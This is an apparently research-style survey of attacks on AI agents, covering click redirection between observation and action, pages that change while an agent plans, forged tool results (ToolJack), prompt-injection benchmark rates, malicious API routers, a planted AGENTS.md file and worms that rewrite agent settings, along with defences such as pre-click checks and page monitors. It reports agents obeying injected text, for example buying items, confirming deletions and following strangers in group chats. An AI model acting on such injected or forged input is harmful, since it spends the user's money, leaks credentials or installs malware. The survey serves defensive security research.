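| Invisible page overlay | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

All three models now have successors, but nobody seems to have published a test of these attacks on the newer models. Better judgement alone wouldn't protect a newer model, because its screenshot contains nothing suspicious. A faster model would leave the attacker less time, but the attacker could also act sooner. More accurate clicking might even make the raised window easier to use, because the attacker wouldn't need to adjust it for each model if they all clicked near the centre of the button.

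### Borrowing an agent's tap on Android

On a phone, an attacker can use the gap between an agent's observation and its click to make the agent press a genuine button in another app. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this Action Rebinding. The attacker in the paper has only an ordinary-looking app, with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous.

In their example, the user asks an agent to write a note in a notes app that the attacker made. The agent takes a screenshot and decides to tap the "new note" button. While the model is working, the notes app opens a shopping app, which Android allows. The shopping app's "Purchase" button is in the same position, so the agent's tap buys something.

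Read literally, Xu's definition doesn't cover this case, because the attacker doesn't control the "Purchase" button. But the attack is more useful to the attacker when the button belongs to another app. Android normally prevents one app from operating another, so the agent's tap does something the notes app couldn't do alone.

The researchers tested six open-source agents and redirected single taps on all of them. The average gap between observation and tap ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and task. The gap was fairly stable for each agent, so an attacker could measure it and the button positions in advance on another phone.

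Longer attacks exploit the agent's tendency to retry. After a redirected tap, the agent is in the wrong app and often returns to the notes app to try again, which gives the attacker another tap to redirect. Restricting an agent to approved apps made this worse, because the agent then went straight back to the notes app. With every agent, the attack achieved at least 10 of 15 goals, which included sending a text message and installing an app.

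Confirmation boxes were harder to get past because they appear in the agent's next screenshot. When a box requested confirmation to delete all the selected files, the agents confirmed in 1 of 60 trials. Qian and colleagues then had the notes app first display a message that the cache was full and needed cleaning. The agents confirmed in 34 of 60 trials, ranging from 3 in 10 for the most resistant agents to 10 in 10 for the least. This part of the attack depends on misleading the model as well as on timing, so a stronger model might resist it better. Most of the agents ran on qwen3-vl-plus, which is now old.

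### Websites that change while the agent is planning

A hostile website can exploit the gap between observation and click without compromising the user's machine. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one test, the user wants a plane ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500 when the agent looks, then changes the price to $700 before the agent clicks.

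Seven of the agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three passed when a page moved or covered the button, because they selected the button itself instead of a point on the screen. If the button disappeared, their click usually failed instead of hitting something else. But they still bought the ticket at $700, because only the price beside the button had changed.

Some of the real-website cases had a strict standard. For example, an agent failed if it reported a Bitcoin price that had changed while it was preparing its answer. Few users would mind that, so the purpose-built pages are better evidence of possible harm.

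### Looking again before the click

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and makes three comparisons with the state of the screen at the first one:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click position.
- It checks whether more than 0.2% of the pixels outside that square have changed.
- It looks for new windows with words such as "alert" or "warning" in their titles.

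If any comparison raises an alarm, the agent doesn't click. The check takes less than a tenth of a second.

With Claude, the defence stopped the attack in all 180 desktop trials, of which 135 used overlays and 45 used the raised window. Half of the 180 trials used the smaller overlays, which hadn't redirected any clicks even without the defence, so the result is slightly less impressive than it sounds.

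Only the check of the square around the click position detected the raised window. Checking the window list failed every time because the hidden window was already on the list when the agent took its first screenshot. A better list would include which windows are visible and which is on top. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a guard from Microsoft Research that compares both before each click, which they ran with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The guard should detect a hidden window rising to the top, but they designed it to prevent accidents and report no trials against an attacker.

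Xu's check stopped only 1 of 45 attacks that used the invisible page overlay, and it caught that one because of an unrelated animation. It missed the other 44 because the two screenshots were practically identical and a layer inside a web page doesn't appear in the list of desktop windows.

Catching the overlay requires checking the page's structure, where the transparent layer appears like any other element. Xu suggests this check but didn't build it. Jiang and colleagues built a similar monitor, which records changes to a page's elements, text and layout while the model is working. If it records any change before the agent clicks, it cancels the click and alerts the user. An agent based on OpenAI's sample software failed all 14 of their cases without the monitor and none with it, over ten runs of each case. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's prompt made no measurable difference.

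The monitor wasn't tested on Xu's overlay. It would probably detect a layer that became active after the screenshot, but an attacker could put an invisible layer in place before the agent looks at the page, leaving no change to record. A more direct check would identify the top element at the click position and compare it with the one the model chose. An agent that works across the desktop would still need Xu's comparison, because a page monitor can't detect another program's window in front of the browser.

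### Harmless changes

Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but many web pages change constantly. Su and colleagues tried a version of Xu's check on 49 tasks with moving or updating pages, again without an attacker. The larger of their two models completed 39.5% of the tasks without the check and 33.3% with it. The smaller model completed 34.7% without it and 32.0% with it. These differences aren't much bigger than the variation between runs, but a real drop is plausible because comparing pixels can't distinguish a dashboard that has refreshed from a button that has moved.

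Their alternative is a small model that continuously monitors the screen and assesses whether a change matters. It can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel an outdated click. With it, the larger model completed 44.2% of the tasks. The small model might also detect a window that suddenly covers a button, although they didn't test it against attacks. It works from screenshots, so it would miss an invisible overlay.

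An agent that detects a change usually runs the model again on a new screenshot, which opens another gap between observation and click. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, show how this can backfire with a task in which the agent has to click a moving balloon. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click hit it in all 100 trials. When the agent noticed the movement and ran the model again, the new click came too late and missed every time.

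When the agent updated only the click position, without running the model again, it hit the balloon in every trial, even at twice that speed. Updating the position works when the right target has moved, but if an attacker's window has covered the target, the agent should stop. An attacker could then keep the agent from finishing by repeatedly changing the screen, but for the bookkeeper that's better than a wrong payment.

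### The time between the last check and the click

Even a perfect check leaves a short interval before the click arrives. In Jiang and colleagues' system it was about 0.13 seconds. They estimate an attacker's chances with a simple model in which the planning time is equally likely to be anything from $a$ to $b$ seconds and the remaining interval lasts $w$ seconds. An attacker who schedules one change to the page can hit that interval with a probability of at most

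$$p_{\max} = \frac{w}{b-a}$$

as long as $w$ is shorter than $b-a$. Their agent took about 10 to 15 seconds to plan, which gives 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice the attack did worse. It succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed time and 3 of 1,000 when the time was random.

These odds apply to a website that has to guess when the check will happen. A program on the user's machine may be able to detect the check instead. The malicious Android app that Zhang and colleagues built detected new screenshot files within milliseconds. If a desktop program could detect the second screenshot in a similar way, it could raise its window immediately after. Xu didn't test this attack.

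File systems largely solved their version of the problem by combining the check and the use into one operation. Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for browsers. The agent would submit a click with a condition, for example that the button at that position still says "Hold" and belongs to the same invoice, and the browser would carry it out only if the condition was true at that moment. Alternatively, the browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the button. Browsers offered neither feature when the paper appeared in March 2026. The operating system would need an equivalent for desktop windows, since a browser doesn't control what other programs put in front of it.

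## Which deceptions models detect and which they accept

A forged tool result works only if the model accepts it, whereas an attacker who moves a window in front of a button doesn't have to convince the model of anything. The model may flag the forgery, ignore it or use it, and its response depends heavily on whether the forgery contains a false instruction, such as to run a command, or only a false fact, such as that an account holds $40.

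A false instruction gives the model a reason to be suspicious because it calls for something the user didn't request, whereas using a false fact, like the altered amount on the bookkeeper's invoice, is consistent with the requested task.

### ToolJack's 14 variants

Once McHugh's program was answering Claude's browser calls, he tried to turn that control into actions. He rewrote his hostile pages in 14 variants, which became harder to recognise as he went along. Preamble describes three stages:

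1. The page contained an open set of instructions for AI assistants, telling them to list the user's tabs and send data to an outside address. Claude identified this as prompt injection, refused, summarised the rest of the page and warned the user.
2. McHugh hid the same instructions from human readers with three styling tricks, such as text in the colour of its background. Claude detected all three. McHugh noted that the address and the wording still looked malicious.
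3. He removed the openly malicious language and disguised the instructions as a website's routine publishing procedure. Claude still flagged the combination of tool use, data collection and concealment.

Preamble also reports dozens of attempts to make Claude run commands on the computer, all of which failed. Claude flagged orders addressed to AI systems and text whose style didn't suit the site it supposedly came from. Strings that looked like access keys led to extra scrutiny. Claude sometimes checked a claim against web search results before acting on it.

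Most of these cues reveal an attacker who wants the agent to do something unusual. They help much less when a page reports a wrong figure in the expected style, and Claude did summarise McHugh's fabricated content as true. Preamble gives false earnings figures and invented product announcements as examples of what an attacker could insert.

Claude can still mislead the user after discarding the open instructions, because if the attacker wrote the whole page, the rest of it is false too. Claude warns the user about one paragraph and summarizes the others without a warning, which might make the others seem checked. The false page in Preamble's video offers fake software, and a user who trusts Claude's summary might install it even if Claude won't.

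Preamble doesn't name the version of Claude it tested or give a success rate for each variant. It credits the refusals both to the model's training and to "safety classifiers", so it's unclear how much of the resistance came from the model itself.

In every published variant, the attacker also requests something the user didn't want. None puts a false account number into an invoice that the user has asked Claude to pay. Preamble concludes that the attack corrupted Claude's information but not its actions, which is fair for what McHugh tried. If the user had made a different request, the corrupted information alone could have caused a harmful action.

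### What an attack success rate counts

ToolJack is a case study, so it can't show how often models accept such deceptions. Larger tests give rates, but they count different events. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 alone contains several kinds of rates, including those from two tests built by the AI security company Gray Swan.

| Test | Where the attacker's text appears | What the rate measures |
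| --- | --- | --- |
| *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* | A hostile tool's name, description, parameters or results | Share of cases where the agent achieved the attacker's goal |
| LivePI, by Zhao and colleagues | Emails, group chats, files, web posts and code | Share of cases where the text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, in Anthropic | Content in coding, tool-use and desktop tasks | Chance that at least one of 1, 10 or 15 attempts works |
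| Gray Swan's Shade attacker, in Anthropic | Content in coding and desktop tasks | Share of all attempts that work, with 200 per scenario |
| Anthropic's browser test, in Anthropic | Web pages, read as text or as screenshots | Share of all attempts that work, with 10 per scenario |

Where an agent encounters an injection can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test. In a test where it operated a screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In LivePI, the same model carried out the attacker's goal in 2% of the email cases and in every group-chat case.

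Nearly all of these rates also measure whether an agent follows instructions, so a model could score a perfect 0% and still accept every false bank balance it reads.

### Orders and statements in tool results

One of the attacks in *MCP Security Bench* relies on a false statement instead of an order. The researchers built 405 hostile versions of working tools and combined them with 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding Californian national parks with hiking trails, to make 2,000 test cases. The tools actually ran, so the researchers could inspect the test machine afterwards to see, for example, whether the agent had changed a file.

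Three of the attacks work through the tool's result:

- In user impersonation, the result claims to come from the user and gives the agent a more urgent task.
- In a false error, the result claims that the tool will work only after the agent follows an instruction.
- In tool transfer, the result states that the tool has been discontinued and names a replacement, which the attacker also controls.

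| Model | User impersonation | False error | Tool transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.9% | 65.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5% | 19.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.6% | 85.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.1% | 25.9% | 8.8% |
| Average of all ten models | 45.7% | 39.2% | 53.8% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed an order in a tool result, but it usually acted on a claim that a tool had moved. An agent has good reason to act on such a claim, since real tools do get replaced.

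The comparison is imperfect because the tool-transfer attack had a milder goal. The replacement tool requested information it didn't need, such as the name of the model, and the attack succeeded if the agent supplied it. GPT-5 supplied such information in 98.75% of cases even without a transfer, so the 75% mostly reflects how often it accepted the replacement. However, GPT-5 might have been more careful if the new tool had requested a password. Qwen3 30B shows the opposite pattern, so the difference doesn't hold for every model.

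*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* tested ten models and concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable, because they are better at using tools and following instructions. All ten are now out of date, and GPT-5 was already an exception, with the lowest attack success rates of the ten for both user impersonation and false errors.

The researchers also tried a separate detector trained on examples of risky tool use. It reduced the average success rate across all attack types from 40% to 29%, but the share of user tasks that agents completed also fell, from 56% to 49%.

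### Attacks on a live machine

Zhao and colleagues tested attacks on OpenClaw, an agent that people run with access to their own files and accounts. They installed it on a rented server and gave it real Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. The attacker's goals included transferring money from the wallet, turning off the firewall and emailing a summary of the inbox to a stranger.

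They ran 169 cases with each of five models:

| Where the hostile text was | Cases | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Files on the machine | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Emails | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public web posts | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. The repository figures come from only four cases, so they indicate a serious weakness but don't show how common it is.

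The group-chat result occurred because OpenClaw put group members' messages into the prompt with the role "user", the same role as its owner's requests, while tool results had a separate role. A stranger in the chat could therefore give orders as if they were the owner, and choosing a better model didn't help. An attacker who controls the agent runtime could deliberately mislabel text in the same way.

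Zhao and colleagues then added a two-layer defence. A filter searches incoming text for known signs of prompt injection, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Before each tool call runs, a second program allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The researchers wrote seven extra rules for the sensitive parts of this machine, such as the wallet's recovery data.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero. In ordinary work, it sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. But the researchers designed the rules around the attacks in their own benchmark and tested them with only one model, and they warn against treating the result as evidence of general protection.

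Every goal in LivePI was an action that the attacker's text or code directed. The defence doesn't check whether the contents of a file or an email are true.

### How well current models resist instructions

Fable 5.1's results are much better than those of the 2025 models, at least against known attacks. Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 public-competition attacks that had worked on many different models. According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

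The other companies' models ran through their public services, which may include extra safeguards, so the comparison between companies is approximate. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks where it operated a screen. Attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time in the tool-use tasks, which are the closest to a forged text result.

Tests with known attacks tend to make a new model look more secure than it is, because a real attacker can adapt. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, improves its attacks through repeated trials. Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it against the newer ones. Anthropic's browser test is less adaptive because it reuses attacks that testers developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

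| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a desktop, Shade attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing, reused attacks | 2.64% | 0% |

In the test that produced the 56.87% figure, all of the successful attacks came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a request triggers a safeguard against hacking. This happened to about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

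The results don't establish that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the safeguard had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. For users, the older model's weakness is also what counts, because that model answers. But 56.87% probably overstates the everyday risk, since a real attacker seldom gets to train on the exact task and then try 200 times.

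Fable 5.1 also has a successor, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. The new system card covers prompt injection again. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The extra safeguards in Anthropic's tests include probes, which scan tool results for anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, a second program also blocked tool calls that seemed dangerous. Neither safeguard checks whether the information in a tool result, such as a bank balance, is true.

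### Whether agents check false facts

In the experiments described earlier, some agents checked a false fact but reported it anyway. They had evidence of a problem and didn't act on it, so better training could help.

Agents check better when they have a trustworthy source to check against, like the audit tool that Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave theirs. Without one, basic probability limits how well even an agent with perfect judgement can detect deception.

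### What a model can learn from the text alone

Let $T$ mean that someone has tampered with the agent's tool results, $H$ that the results are honest, and $x$ everything the agent has read. Bayes' rule describes how reading $x$ should change the odds of tampering:

$$\frac{P(T \mid x)}{P(H \mid x)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(x \mid H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often this exact text would appear with tampering and without it.

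Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 1% of the invoices an agent reads are forged. Suppose also that 20% of forged invoices order AI assistants to run a command, but only one in 10,000 honest invoices does. Such an order is then 2,000 times as likely to appear in a forged invoice as in an honest one. Finding one raises the odds that the invoice is forged from 1:99 to 2,000:99, a probability of about 95%, so a model that refuses the order is responding to strong evidence.

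Now suppose the invoice is for $2,100, in the supplier's usual format, with no instructions. If the attacker's forgeries match the supplier's real invoices in every respect, including the range of amounts, this text is equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio is 1:

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1 = \frac{1}{99}$$

The probability of tampering stays at 1% after the agent reads the invoice. A more capable model would get the same answer, because the text contains no evidence about tampering.

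The same limit applies to any automatic detector. If forged and genuine invoices have the same mix of contents, a detector that flags 90% of the forged ones also flags 90% of the genuine ones. If 1% of invoices are forged, only 1% of its alarms would be correct.

Claude rejected many of McHugh's forgeries because of their content, although Preamble writes that an agent has no mechanism for telling forged tool results from real ones. Preamble's reason is that both arrive in the same format through the same channel, which is correct, but their content can still differ. The likelihood ratio is 1 only if an honest supplier is just as likely as the attacker to send the same text, not merely able to send it.

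That condition can be hard for an attacker to meet, because most attackers want something. Suppose 80% of forged invoices announce new bank details, compared with 2% of honest ones. New bank details then have a likelihood ratio of 40, which raises the probability of tampering from 1% to about 29%. That is far from proof, but it's easily enough to justify phoning the supplier.

Other information the agent already has, such as the purchase order for $1,200, can also raise the ratio, but an attacker who can forge that information too can bring it back towards 1.

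### Checking outside the attacker's control

Suppose the agent asks the bookkeeper to compare the $2,100 invoice with the copy the supplier sent to her phone. The attacker controls her computer but not her phone.

The two copies might differ even without an attack, perhaps because the supplier has since corrected the invoice. If they differ for 2% of genuine invoices and 95% of forged ones, a mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5, in favor of forgery, and a match has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.05.

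| Result of the check | Likelihood ratio | Probability of tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 1 | 1% |
| The phone shows a different amount | 47.5 | About 32% |
| The phone shows the same amount | About 0.05 | About 0.05% |

Forged invoices are rare in this example, so tampering is still less likely than not after one disagreement. If the bookkeeper then calls the supplier and finds a second disagreement, the probability of tampering rises to about 96%, assuming the call is as reliable as the phone copy and independent of it.

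Suppose the agent instead opens the supplier's invoice archive in the same compromised browser. The attacker's program can intercept that request too and return a matching copy. If it produces matches as often as the real archive would, 98% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a match is 0.98 / 0.98, or 1, so a match leaves the probability of tampering at 1%.

This check can be worse than no check if the agent treats the archive as independent, because it would lower its estimate to about 0.05% although the true probability hasn't changed. Ten matching pages from the same browser are no better evidence than one if the same program can write all ten.

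An attacker can fake web search results this way only if the results pass through software the attacker controls. A program that controls only the browser tools can't alter a search that runs on the AI company's own servers, but it can invent the results if the agent opens a search engine in the compromised browser. Preamble doesn't report which kind of search Claude used when it checked McHugh's claims.

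Even a search that hasn't been tampered with can check only what is on the public web. It might show that a supposed fix for a programming error is bogus, but it won't find the firm's bank balance or the supplier's latest invoice. To check those, the agent needs a separate connection to the bank or supplier, or a person who can look on another device. Someone has to set up that route in advance, because a compromised browser can also give the agent false information about where to check.

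## Whether a compromised machine makes the attack irrelevant

A program that can forge an invoice on the bookkeeper's computer can usually also steal her bank login. Why would an attacker with that much access bother deceiving the agent?

### The case for irrelevance

If the malicious program runs under the bookkeeper's account, it can read the firm's files, record her keystrokes and copy the data that keeps her logged in to the bank. An attacker who wants to steal $2,100 through the agent has to forge an invoice, keep it consistent with everything else the agent reads, and hope nobody notices. The program can instead wait until she logs in and make the transfer itself.

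Preamble concedes most of this, writing that the ordinary abilities of such an attacker "equal or exceed" what ToolJack provides through the bridge. Anthropic gave the same reason for classifying the report as "Informative", a label for reports that a company finds useful but doesn't treat as vulnerabilities. According to Preamble, Anthropic's position is that Claude Desktop doesn't defend the boundary between programs run by the same user.

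Hand submitted Origin's findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and Anthropic closed the report because the attack required code running on the machine. One of those findings supports Anthropic's argument. The Chrome extension stored login tokens for Anthropic's services unencrypted on the disk, so a program that could read them could use the account without deceiving Claude.

### What browser makers say about local attackers

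Anthropic's position matches long-standing practice among browser makers. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, states that no application can defend against someone who runs software with the user's privileges. Such an attacker can replace the browser's files, change its settings and read all the user's data. Chromium takes the same view of infected machines, and its *Security FAQ* extends this view to malware that adds a hostile extension from outside the browser.

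Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* paraphrases one common kind of report as "If I add executable code to a device, said device can execute it." It explains that on Windows, an ordinary program can run its own code inside another program, such as the Edge browser, at the same privilege level.

Chromium argues that a defence is impossible, whereas Anthropic argues that the attack gives the attacker nothing extra. Chromium's argument doesn't establish Anthropic's, because an application might be unable to stop an attack that still does new harm.

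Google has since addressed part of the problem. *Device-Bound Session Credentials* (2023), by Google engineers Birgisson and Monsen, states that "Browsers cannot protect against malware of same privilege" and proposes giving that protective role to more privileged parts of the operating system. Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) announced a system service that checks which program is asking before it decrypts Chrome's cookies. Malware then needs higher privileges or has to inject code into Chrome, which antivirus software is more likely to notice.

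Device-bound sessions, which tie a login to a key held in the computer's hardware, became publicly available in Chrome for Windows in April 2026. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports a significant drop in session theft but gives no figure. In May 2026, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) announced that the feature was on by default for Workspace, Google's business suite.

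Device-bound sessions don't protect against malware that stays on the machine. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), lists this protection as a non-goal, because a program running as the user can probably still use the key. The standard is meant to stop malware from taking the login elsewhere and force it to act locally, where it's easier to detect. This could make agents with browser access more attractive to attackers, since they are a convenient way to act locally, but that is still speculation.

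### A machine the attacker hasn't compromised

Preamble's best reply is that the token stolen in the ToolJack attack also worked on the user's other devices. Malware on a bookkeeper's home laptop could therefore deceive the agent in her office browser. The attacker has no program on the office computer, so the argument that they could already do anything there fails.

McHugh demonstrated this kind of reach between his own devices. Ordinary session theft gives an attacker some of this reach, because a stolen webmail login may also work from anywhere. But it wouldn't normally give access to a website that opens only on the office network, or to an account that the bookkeeper uses only at work. Anthropic's reasoning, as Preamble reports it, addresses the first machine but not the second.

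But this is mainly a problem with the token. If the token worked only on the device that received it, the attacker would lose the extra reach, even though the agent still couldn't authenticate a tool result.

### Approvals that the program can't give

A process running as the user has nearly all of the user's authority on that machine, so the agent rarely has permissions that the process couldn't use or steal. The main exceptions are actions that need a person. If the bank asks the bookkeeper to approve each payment on her phone, malware on her computer can't approve it for her, but a false report from her agent might persuade her to do so.

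The history of banking trojans is evidence that deceiving the user can be worth the effort even on a fully compromised machine. Criminals who already controlled a customer's browser still paid for web injects, partly because a password didn't always get them past the bank's checks and they needed the customer's help.

Criminals could do this long before agents existed, as the same history shows. A forged tool result adds the most to the attack when the bookkeeper has stopped looking at the bank's page and relies on the agent's summary of it. ToolJack demonstrated false summaries, but nobody appears to have demonstrated the full sequence from a forged tool result to a payment that a person approves.

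### False advice

Preamble also argues that an attacker's only goal can be to plant false information. Suppose a forged news article leads the agent to report that the paper supplier is close to bankruptcy, so the firm moves its business to a competitor. No money has gone missing, and an authorised employee made every decision.

A same-user process could instead change the article in the browser or edit a report on the disk, but other people might then see the false text. A forged tool result goes only to the agent, so it is somewhat better hidden, though it can still leave traces. A saved conversation may contain the forged article, while the browser's history would have no record of a visit to that page. An investigator who had a reason to look could find the mismatch.

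ToolJack demonstrates the false summary but not its consequences. No published study measures how often people act on such advice or how long they take to discover the deception.

Security policies offer little protection against false advice, even when it comes from an ordinary web page. Chromium accepts reports of page content that makes Chrome's AI features take harmful actions or leak information. It doesn't treat misleading output alone as a vulnerability, so the bankruptcy story would probably need evidence of further harm to qualify.

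### Footholds weaker than a same-user process

The argument that the attack is irrelevant is much weaker when the attacker has only a browser extension. ClaudeBleed gave an extension access to accounts it couldn't reach on its own. LayerX demonstrated this by sending emails and taking source code from a private GitHub repository.

Anthropic also treated this report differently. LayerX submitted it on 27 April 2026, and Anthropic replied the next day that it was already working on a fix for the same issue, then released changes on 6 May. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes a later disagreement, in which Anthropic closed two reports as resolved but Manifold Security maintained that the bypass still worked eight releases later. Both companies accepted that the extension should resist this kind of attacker, but they disagreed about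 whether it did.

Most of ClaudeBleed involved giving Claude commands. Only the page edits, such as renaming the "Share" button, changed what Claude saw, so the case is better evidence about weak footholds than about false observations. The malicious Android app that replaced saved screenshots is a closer example of false observations, although it did so only in researchers' tests.

### Agents that run elsewhere

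Preamble expects the need for local access to become less of an obstacle as companies run agents in the cloud, where an attacker might need only a stolen login. This is a forecast, since McHugh tested a desktop application. However, researchers have studied one kind of remote intermediary that could carry out a similar attack.

Some developers connect their agents to models through an API router (or relay), a service that forwards requests to several AI companies. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that every tool input and output passes through the router in plain text. A dishonest router could therefore replace a tool result before it reaches the model, without access to the user's machine.

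Some routers do tamper with agents' traffic. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code, 17 used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. This is the closest published evidence to live tool-result replacement outside a demonstration. But the routers injected the code into the model's replies to the agent, which travel in the opposite direction from tool results, so the code changes what the agent does while the model still reads genuine tool results.

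In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) screened 3,332 responses from 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injections. Four relays returned tool calls when the request had disabled tools, but none did when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Wu and colleagues don't accuse any relay of malicious conduct.

The two results are compatible. Nine out of 428 is about 2.1%, and if that were the true rate everywhere, a random sample of 20 relays would contain no malicious ones about 65% of the time:

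$$\left(1-\frac{9}{428}\right)^{20} \approx 0.65$$

Neither sample was random. Wu and colleagues chose services with public prices and ordinary payment methods, while Liu and colleagues bought some of theirs on Chinese marketplaces and collected the free ones from public communities. Wu and colleagues also sent harmless, standalone requests, which might not trigger a router that attacks only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues found two such routers.

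On a shared computer, a program running under a colleague's account would normally lack the access that Hand and McHugh had, unless the colleague was an administrator. No published work seems to demonstrate one ordinary user forging results for another user's agent on the same machine.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Attackers have already targeted agents on real users' machines, mostly by planting instructions. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a case on a customer's computer in which the company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder.

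Developers use AGENTS.md files to give coding agents standing instructions for a project. When Codex starts in the project's folder, it reads the file and follows it. In this case, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to change its own configuration. That change could have let the attacker install malware or take the agent's login token.

Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever Security proposes that a website saved it, because a web page can download a file to that folder without a click and choose its name. The researchers built a page that did this and reproduced the attack with both Codex and Claude Code. For Codex, they used the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine. The test makes the website explanation plausible, though another program could have written the file.

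Browser rules allow a web page to save a file. Microsoft calls this expected behaviour, and Chromium's FAQ states that "simply downloading a file is not a security decision - running it is though!" Operating systems warn users before running a downloaded program, but they show no warning for AGENTS.md because it is only text. When an agent follows the instructions in that file, saving the file has the same effect as running it.

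Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. Elsewhere in the same article, it gives half as the share of companies whose employees use such agents at all, which would be much less worrying. Forever Security sells protection against these attacks, so the claim about the Downloads folder needs better support.

The attacker in this case didn't need to compromise the machine first, so the objection about compromised machines doesn't apply. The attack is indirect prompt injection, with the hostile text in an unusually trusted place. It isn't tool-result replacement, because the agent received an accurate copy of a file on the disk and no program intercepted it.

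### Worms that change agents' settings

Malware that has a foothold on a machine has also started to target agents. Four reports describe worms and related campaigns that spread through software packages and code repositories: CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026), and Fogel's *Your agents answer to Hades* (2026) and *ChainDrop* (2026).

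| Malware | First or main report | What it changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SANDWORM_MODE | February 2026 | Added a malicious tool server to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and other applications | The server told agents to collect passwords and keys |
| Hades | June 2026 | Added agent settings files to every repository the victim could edit | A credential stealer ran when a developer opened the repository |
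| Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma | July 2026 | Added start-up commands and written instructions to agents' settings | The malware ran again in each new session |
| ChainDrop | August 2026 | Added start-up commands for Claude Code and the editor VS Code | The malware could run when a developer opened the repository |

Hades reached 73 Microsoft repositories, according to Fogel. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* had examined the underlying weakness. Anyone who can edit a shared project can add commands to a settings file, and the attacker gets a foothold on colleagues' computers when those commands run there.

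The SANDWORM_MODE worm is the most relevant case in this dispute because it stole credentials directly and also tried to make agents steal them. The worm's makers would have had no reason to add the second method if agents were useless to malware already on the machine. Using an agent may help conceal the theft. CrowdStrike, which sells malware detection software, investigated 14 of the worm's behaviours. Only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers, because coding agents also routinely run commands and edit settings.

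However, SC Media reported that Socket, the company that first described the worm, thought the makers were probably still testing and developing it. CrowdStrike explains what the rogue server was built to do but doesn't say how many agents obeyed it.

### No reported case of live replacement

None of these reports describes malware that replaced another tool's results while an agent was working, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public account of a real attack that did this. SANDWORM_MODE's server could in principle have returned false data from its own tools, but the reports mention only instructions to steal credentials. The other campaigns used agents mainly to start their malware.

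The simplest explanation is that attackers don't yet need to forge results. These campaigns sought passwords, keys and access to more repositories, which malware can often take directly. Forging a believable series of web pages is more work and makes sense mainly when the attacker wants the user or the agent to make a particular decision.

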